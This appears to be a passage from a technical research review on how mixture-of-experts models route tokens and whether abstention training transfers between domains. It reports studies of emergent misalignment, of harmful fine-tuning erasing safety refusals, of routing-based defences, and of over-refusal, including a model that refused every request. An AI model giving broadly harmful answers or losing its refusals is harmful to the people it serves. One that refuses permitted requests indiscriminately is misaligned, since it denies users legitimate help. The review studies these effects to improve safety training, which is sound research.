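Some narrow training spreads much further than abstention does. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that such training shifted the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-32B models in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads most associated with the misalignment were the same in every separately fine-tuned model, which fits the shared-disposition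 view. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more often in larger ones. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are both dense, so their results don't show whether harmful training spreads as widely in mixture-of-experts models, where much of the change can go into experts.

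### Why a sparse model needs a dense comparison

Differences in format, the choice of training examples, badly sorted questions and a poorly designed reward can all limit transfer in dense models too, so poor transfer in a sparse model would not be enough to show that routing caused it.

The useful measure is the difference in transfer between a sparse and a dense model. If training on medicine improves the dense model's abstention by 40 points in medicine and 20 in law, its relative gain is 20/40, or 0.5. If the sparse model improves by 40 and 16 points, its relative gain is 0.4. Routing could explain the difference of 0.1, but not the remaining shortfall of 0.5 from full transfer, which the dense model also has.

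A single pair of models would probably not reveal a gap that small. In An and colleagues' experiment, R-Tuning on trivia gave Llama3-8B relative gains of 0.60 on Natural Questions and 1.45 on SciQ, but gave Qwen3-8B only 0.27 and 0.03. These ratios are rough because the abstention score depends on how many questions each model gets wrong, but the two dense models still differed widely under the same recipe. A researcher would need several dense and sparse models, preferably from the same developers, to separate the effect of routing from ordinary variation between models.

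Some reasonable pairs of dense and sparse models exist. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a sparse model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, so a researcher could repeat An and colleagues' training on it and compare the results directly. OLMo2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B also come from one developer and use a similar number of parameters per token. In both pairs, the sparse model has more parameters in total and probably knows more, so sorting the questions separately for each model would produce different numbers of "I don't know" examples. The researcher could equalise these numbers, then compare abstention on legal questions that the two models answer with equal confidence.

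The timing of the test could also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the training task. If abstention also spreads late, and at a different rate in sparse models, researchers who test only once, at the end of a short training run, could mistake a delay for a failure to transfer. Testing both models at several points during training, and comparing them when they have improved equally in medicine, would avoid this mistake.

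## Whether fine-tuning changes the experts or the routes

Fine-tuning can teach a sparse model to abstain by changing how its experts process tokens or by changing which experts the router selects. If abstention on medical questions depends on new routes, it will transfer to legal questions only if training also reroutes those questions. Researchers have separated these two effects for safety refusals, but apparently not for abstention. Several teams have also measured how much post-training changes the routes.

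### How far supervised fine-tuning moves the routes

The clearest measurement of how much fine-tuning changes routing comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*. They fine-tuned one copy of Moonlight-16B-A3B on 20,000 mathematics examples and another on 20,000 coding examples. The model has two shared experts and selects 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. They then ran new text from each domain through the original model and the copy fine-tuned on that domain. On average, only 47 to 48% of the experts selected for a token were the same in both, or fewer than three of the six. Random selections would share about 9%.

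This seems hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that post-training barely changes the ranking of a model's neurons. The studies used different models and different measures. Zhou and colleagues added up each neuron's contribution over many tokens, which can hide changes in routing. If one symbol moves from expert 5 to expert 9 and an equally common symbol moves the other way, both routes change, but each expert still handles as many tokens as before.

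*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* compares Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version fine-tuned for Japanese. In the deepest layers, the two versions spread Japanese tokens across the experts with almost the same unevenness, whereas continued pre-training, a longer stage of training on ordinary text, changed the spread substantially. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb Qwen3's routing less than Moonlight's. The same caution applies here, though, because tokens can move to different experts without changing how evenly they are spread.

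The most useful measurement for studying transfer would be how much routing on legal text changes after training on medicine, but Lee and colleagues measured routing only on the domain they trained on.

### Rerouting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also moves the routes, and there the movement can disrupt training itself. To save computation, developers often train on answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. They correct for the difference by giving each token this weight:

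ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the older model

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, cite earlier estimates that about 10% of the selected experts change after an update. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 selections per token (8 in each of 48 layers), so about 38 would change. A token's probability can then change sharply even if the parameters have hardly changed. Training algorithms limit the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one when it is too far from 1, which discards some of the learning signal. Training with GRPO, a common algorithm, lowered Qwen3's average mathematics score from 74.2 to 71.5.

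Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of holding the routes still in a small model that uses one expert per token: freezing the router, copying the older router's scores and reusing the older selections. None of them made training stable enough. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports, by contrast, that reusing old routes let GRPO converge normally, though on a much larger model. Zhang and colleagues' alternative lets the routes move but reduces the influence of tokens whose routing has changed a lot. It multiplies each token's ratio by a factor:

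γ = exp(−average of |log new weight − log old weight|)

The average covers the experts that the older model selected in each layer. If each of their routing weights has doubled or halved, γ is 0.5. Qwen3's average score rose to 77.1 with this method, slightly above the 76.4 of the two best alternatives. The share of tokens that kept their routes from one update to the next also grew during training, so the 10% changes don't simply add up over a whole run.

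Rewarding a sparse model for abstaining therefore probably changes its routes as well, whether or not the new routes help it abstain.

### Why developers freeze the router or drop load balancing

The router has already learned uneven preferences before fine-tuning starts, and a load-balancing loss during fine-tuning would partly erase them. Lee and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge, a training toolkit, offers settings without load balancing. Unsloth, another toolkit, disables router training.

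Routes can move even when the router is frozen, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that changes in the vectors it receives cause most of the movement. One of their methods, Router-L2, penalises changes to the router's own parameters:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average squared change in the router's parameters

Even with λ set to 10,000, the share of experts that stayed the same was only about 1 percentage point higher in mathematics, and 0.4 points higher in coding, than after ordinary fine-tuning. The other anchoring method in the table, Router Prior Bias, adds a bonus during training to the experts that the original router favoured for the same question or answer.

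| Fine-tuning of Moonlight | Experts kept, mathematics | Experts kept, coding | Mathematics score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no load balancing | 46.9% | 48.2% | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| With load balancing | 42.0% | 39.1% | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Router Prior Bias | 48.5% | 48.1% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Router-L2 | 48.0% | 48.6% | 44.4 | 41.5 |

Load balancing changed the routes most. The two anchoring methods kept almost the same share of the original experts as ordinary fine-tuning did, but improved accuracy over it by 13 to 16 points, so the gain can't come from leaving individual tokens on their old routes. Lee and colleagues attribute it to a gentle constraint on the router during training. After coding training, the average over nine benchmarks was 39.7 with this constraint and 32.7 with none. It was 31.5 when they instead forced all the tokens of a question through the experts that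 the original router favoured for the question as a whole.

Anchoring the router helped Moonlight a great deal, but it does not reliably improve sparse models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Router Prior Bias scored 57.6 after mathematics training, compared with 57.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 63.1 after coding training, compared with 64.1.

He and colleagues also keep the routing close to the original, but they do so with the two permanently active experts described earlier. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method changed the experts' outputs more and the routing much less. It beat the best alternative methods by about 2.5 points on average in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. On Qwen1.5-MoE, dropping the load-balancing loss raised the mathematics average from 56.4 to 59.0. A bias towards experts useful for the task added 0.4 points, and making two experts permanently active added another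 4.0. Most of the gain came from giving every token the same two experts. If a developer trained medical abstention this way, legal questions would also pass through those two experts, so abstention should carry over better even on the route-bound view.

Deliberately changing the routing can also help. *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) describes training only a few routers so that related tasks use related experts. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sparse models on questions in six languages. When a model answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, they pushed its routing for that language towards the English pattern. Accuracy averaged 2.4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, improving in 53 of 54 comparisons and tying in the other.

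Deng and colleagues also found that useful routes carry over between languages. When they trained on Arabic or Bengali using the experts they had identified in Chinese, roughly half of the gain remained. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite's middle layers, the experts most associated with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 between languages, but only 0.05 with the experts most associated with MMLU, which is no more than chance. If abstention relied on such experts, it could still work when the medical questions were translated but fail on a different kind of task.

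### Routing drift and the loss of safety refusals

If refusals depend on particular routes, further training that disturbs those routes should weaken them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, tested this by fine-tuning models that already refused harmful requests. They measured the change in routing at the last token of each harmful request by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new routing weights:

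KL(p, q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i), summed over all experts i

Here p_i is expert i's weight before fine-tuning and q_i is its weight afterwards. The divergence is 0 if the weights have not changed. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the divergence grew as training continued, and harmful responses became more common. Both increases occurred even when the training data were harmless general instructions, but they were much larger when harmful examples were added.

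The correlation is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. Kim and colleagues' intervention is more informative. During fine-tuning, they periodically added a step that reduced the routing divergence on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to a separate set of requests after training that included 500 harmful examples.

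| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With routing held near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |

The first three models learned to summarise dialogues almost as well with the extra steps as without them. OLMoE scored 48.9 with the steps and 49.3 without.

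The added steps target the routing, but they may protect refusals by preserving a signal of harm in the residual stream. A model can keep its old router scores by keeping the router's input vector close to its old value, so the preserved routes could be a by-product. To tell whether the routes or the signal protects refusals, a researcher could replay the original routes in an ordinarily fine-tuned model and see whether its refusals return.

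### Refusal training with the original routes restored

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment by teaching models to refuse and then restoring the old routes. They used three families of disguised harmful request, called A, B and C here. Before training, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 47% of requests in family A, 10% in B and 24% in C. A language model graded the responses, and a second one gave similar grades in a partial check.

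They compared ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters with their own method, RASA (routing-aware safety alignment), which repeats these steps:

1. Pair each disguised request that the model answers with a plain version that it refuses.
2. For each expert, take the share of disguised requests that activate it and subtract the share of plain requests that do. Select the experts with the largest differences, which in OLMoE means 128 of 1,024 for each batch.
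3. Freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router so that disguised requests follow, on average, the same routes as the plain ones.

Liang and colleagues tested how much each trained model relied on new routes. They recorded the experts that the original OLMoE selected while reading each disguised request, then forced the trained models to use those same experts while reading it. The trained models selected their own experts while writing the response. The table gives the share of harmless responses.

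| Family | Original model | All parameters trained: own routes | All parameters trained: original routes | RASA: own routes | RASA: original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the original routes removed 51 to 73% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, but only 4 to 11% of the improvement from RASA. The parameters were the same with and without the restored routes, so the ordinarily trained model's refusals depended partly on its new routes. The drop in Mixtral was similar, at about 0.4.

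Restoring the original routes left the model's scores 0.14 to 0.44 above their original values, so rerouting explains only part of the improvement. Liang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning had also changed some experts so that they favoured refusal. That is very likely, since every expert the training examples used received a gradient. But attention, the embeddings and the output matrix changed too, and the model could still choose new experts while writing. Any of these may have contributed to the remaining improvement, so it doesn't measure how much the changes to the experts contributed.

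Forcing old routes on a model can also damage it, because its experts have adapted to the new routes. But a model that wrote nonsense would still count as harmless, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The ordinarily trained model must have started giving harmful answers again.

The comparison with RASA is less even. The fourth step keeps RASA's routes close to the original ones, with a KL divergence of only 0.004 to 0.006, compared with 0.022 to 0.054 after ordinary fine-tuning. Restoring the original routes therefore changed little in the RASA model. A stricter test would force both models onto routes that differ equally from their own.

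Liang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning sends disguised requests to experts that were already safe. In their ablations, though, sending disguised requests along the routes of plain ones was not enough to make OLMoE refuse them. When they skipped the third step and trained only the router, the model gave harmless responses to 18% of family A and 8% of family B, no better than before training. When they skipped the fourth step and trained only the selected experts, it gave harmless responses to 100% of family A, 90% of family B and 88% of family C. New routes probably help mainly when they lead to parameters that training has also changed.

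### Restoring and transplanting the selected experts

Liang and colleagues next tested whether RASA's refusals came from the experts it had trained. In the RASA version of OLMoE, they restored the original parameters of the selected experts, which were 10 to 15% of each layer. The share of harmless responses fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. Copying the selected experts from the trained model into the original one raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

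The transplant is the more convincing test because the rest of the model had received no refusal training. Changing about an eighth of the experts produced roughly 70% of the full improvement, with the original router still in place. The tendency to decline can therefore be stored in a small fraction of a sparse model's experts.

The comparison with random experts is weaker evidence. Over all of training, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, so about three quarters of any random group would never have changed, and restoring their original parameters would do nothing. The experiment also used a model whose training was confined to chosen experts. It shows that experts can store the habit, but ordinary fine-tuning may distribute it differently.

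In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) give a second example of refusals placed in experts. They started with a dense model of 7 billion parameters, kept its feed-forward networks as one expert per layer, and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. While training the safety expert, they froze attention but let the embeddings and output matrix change. The model's safety score rose from 51.3 to 94.6. They then combined all the experts in one model, averaged the shared parts and trained only the routers. The combined model scored 94.0, compared with 74.9 for a version without the safety expert.

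Averaging would have diluted the safety run's changes to the embeddings and output matrix, so most of this behaviour was probably in the safety expert. But the router had been trained on safety examples and could learn when to use that expert. Routing may be harder to learn for abstention, because the wording of a request shows whether it is harmful more clearly than whether the model can answer it correctly.

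Other behaviour needed changes outside the experts. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared parts throughout post-training made the new experts much worse, and they unfroze attention for reinforcement learning. They suggest that pre-training mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can store, while post-training changes broader behaviour, including patterns of attention. Abstention could involve both knowledge and behaviour, since the model must check what it knows and then act on the result.

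### Transfer between families of disguised requests

Liang and colleagues also tested whether refusals learned on one family of disguised requests carried over to the others. They trained OLMoE with RASA and tested it on a different set of harmful topics. The table gives the share of harmless responses.

| Training | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
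| Family A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Family B | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Family C | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Refusal transferred almost perfectly to new topics within the same family but poorly to other families, with scores of 0.18 to 0.55. Training on all three families removed most of the gap. This pattern resembles what the route-bound view predicts, since RASA trains only the experts associated with the family in its training data. Most of those experts were in the first four layers, where routing depends heavily on the tokens themselves. These experts may respond more to the wording of a disguise than to the harm behind it.

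However, overlap between the selected experts doesn't explain the pattern. The Jaccard similarity was 0.38 for A and B, 0.35 for B and C, and 0.31 for A and C, all well above the 0.07 expected by chance. A and B had the most overlap but slightly less transfer than the other two pairs. Training on C also helped with A far more than training on A helped with C, although overlap is the same in both directions. These results don't support the route-bound view, but three pairs with such similar overlap are too few to test it properly.

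Poor transfer was also specific to RASA. The scores for other ways of training on family A alone come from adding the changes in Liang and colleagues' ablations to their main results. Over-refusal is the share of requests the model refuses on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| What training on family A changed in OLMoE | Harmless on A | Harmless on B | Harmless on C | Over-refusal |
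|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| RASA's selected experts | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Randomly chosen experts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| All parameters | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Training a random group of experts made the model refuse requests from all three families, with much less over-refusal than training everything. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a general disturbance of the routes, but they don't report how that model behaves with the original routes. Another possibility is that random experts, unlike the selected ones, are spread over all the layers and process many kinds of text. Refusal trained into them would then affect many other requests.

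In either case, a habit can spread widely even when a developer trains only routed experts. How far it spreads depends on which experts the training changes, so limited spread after training one set of experts is weak evidence about sparse models in general.

Liang and colleagues also didn't train a dense model on the same examples, so we don't know whether its refusals would have spread further between families than RASA's, or whether it would have over-refused less than OLMoE did after ordinary fine-tuning. Dense models can also learn to refuse particular wording. Restoring the routes showed that routing contributed to refusals in the ordinarily trained model, but not that a sparse model transfers refusal less well than a dense one.

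### Over-refusal and too much abstention

The ordinarily trained models refused new families reliably partly because they tended to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning raised over-refusal from 0.05 to between 0.50 and 0.97, depending on the training family. RASA raised it to between 0.09 and 0.16 after training on one family, and to 0.24 after training on all three. In OLMoE, over-refusal after ordinary fine-tuning was between 0.72 and 1.00.

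The most extreme case was OLMoE after ordinary fine-tuning on family B. It refused every harmless request on XSTest, and its scores fell to 0.00 on MMLU and 0.01 on GSM8K. Random guessing would give 0.25 on MMLU, so the model had evidently stopped answering. It had probably learned to refuse any request, so its perfect refusal rate on family A is not meaningful evidence of transfer.

The training examples probably encouraged this. RASA's examples all end in a refusal, and ordinary fine-tuning apparently used the same ones, so the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. RASA limits the damage by training few experts and controlling the router. R-Tuning instead mixes questions the model should answer with ones it should decline, which trains the model to tell them apart.

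Too much abstention would be just as easy to mistake for successful transfer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 legal questions correctly and 40 wrongly. After training on medicine, it declines 38 of the 40 it used to get wrong, but also 45 of the 60 it used to get right. Its hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions) falls from 100% to 2/85, or about 2%, while its correct answers fall from 60 to 15. This would look like evidence against the route-bound view, even though the model had only learned to say "I don't know" to most questions.

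A test of abstention would benefit from a set of legal questions, similar to XSTest, that look obscure but that the original model answers reliably. For example, a question might mention a little-known statute but ask only for the ordinary meaning of a common legal term. If medical training made the model decline such questions, it would have learned to react to unfamiliar wording rather than to missing knowledge.

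### Which conclusions apply to abstention

Fine-tuning can produce a new behaviour that depends partly on new routes, so abstention training could too. Replaying the routes from before training in the trained model would reveal this dependence. Researchers should replay them while the model writes its response as well as while it reads the prompt, because whether it answers or abstains may depend on the first words of the response.

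Routed experts can probably also hold a habit of saying "I don't know", since RASA trained experts to produce refusals and its training step doesn't require the request to be harmful. This inference covers only the act of declining. The transplant doesn't show that the same experts could detect missing knowledge, which they would need to do to abstain at the right times.

Restoring the routes removed more than half of the refusals that ordinary fine-tuning had added to OLMoE, but some of the fine-tuned models refused almost indiscriminately. The effect may not be the same size in a model that has learned to abstain only when it lacks knowledge, which might depend on its routes much more or much less.

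Poor transfer between families A, B and C also does not imply poor transfer between medicine and law. The families differ in how they present a request, so moving between them is more like moving abstention training from multiple-choice to open-ended questions than like changing the subject. RASA's refusals held up well when only the topic changed, which is, if anything, mildly encouraging for transfer between subjects. However, all of those topics were harmful, and a model can detect harm without knowing the answer.

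RASA's method of choosing experts also depends on disguised and plain requests using noticeably different experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the experts involved in recalling a fact were mostly specific to the question, so medical questions that a model can and can't answer may not differ as consistently. A researcher could check this before fine-tuning by computing the same difference in expert use between answerable and unanswerable questions, first in medicine and then in law. If the same experts showed large differences in both subjects, training them on medical questions would be a promising way to produce abstention in law. If the differences were small or unrelated, RASA would have no useful set of experts to train.
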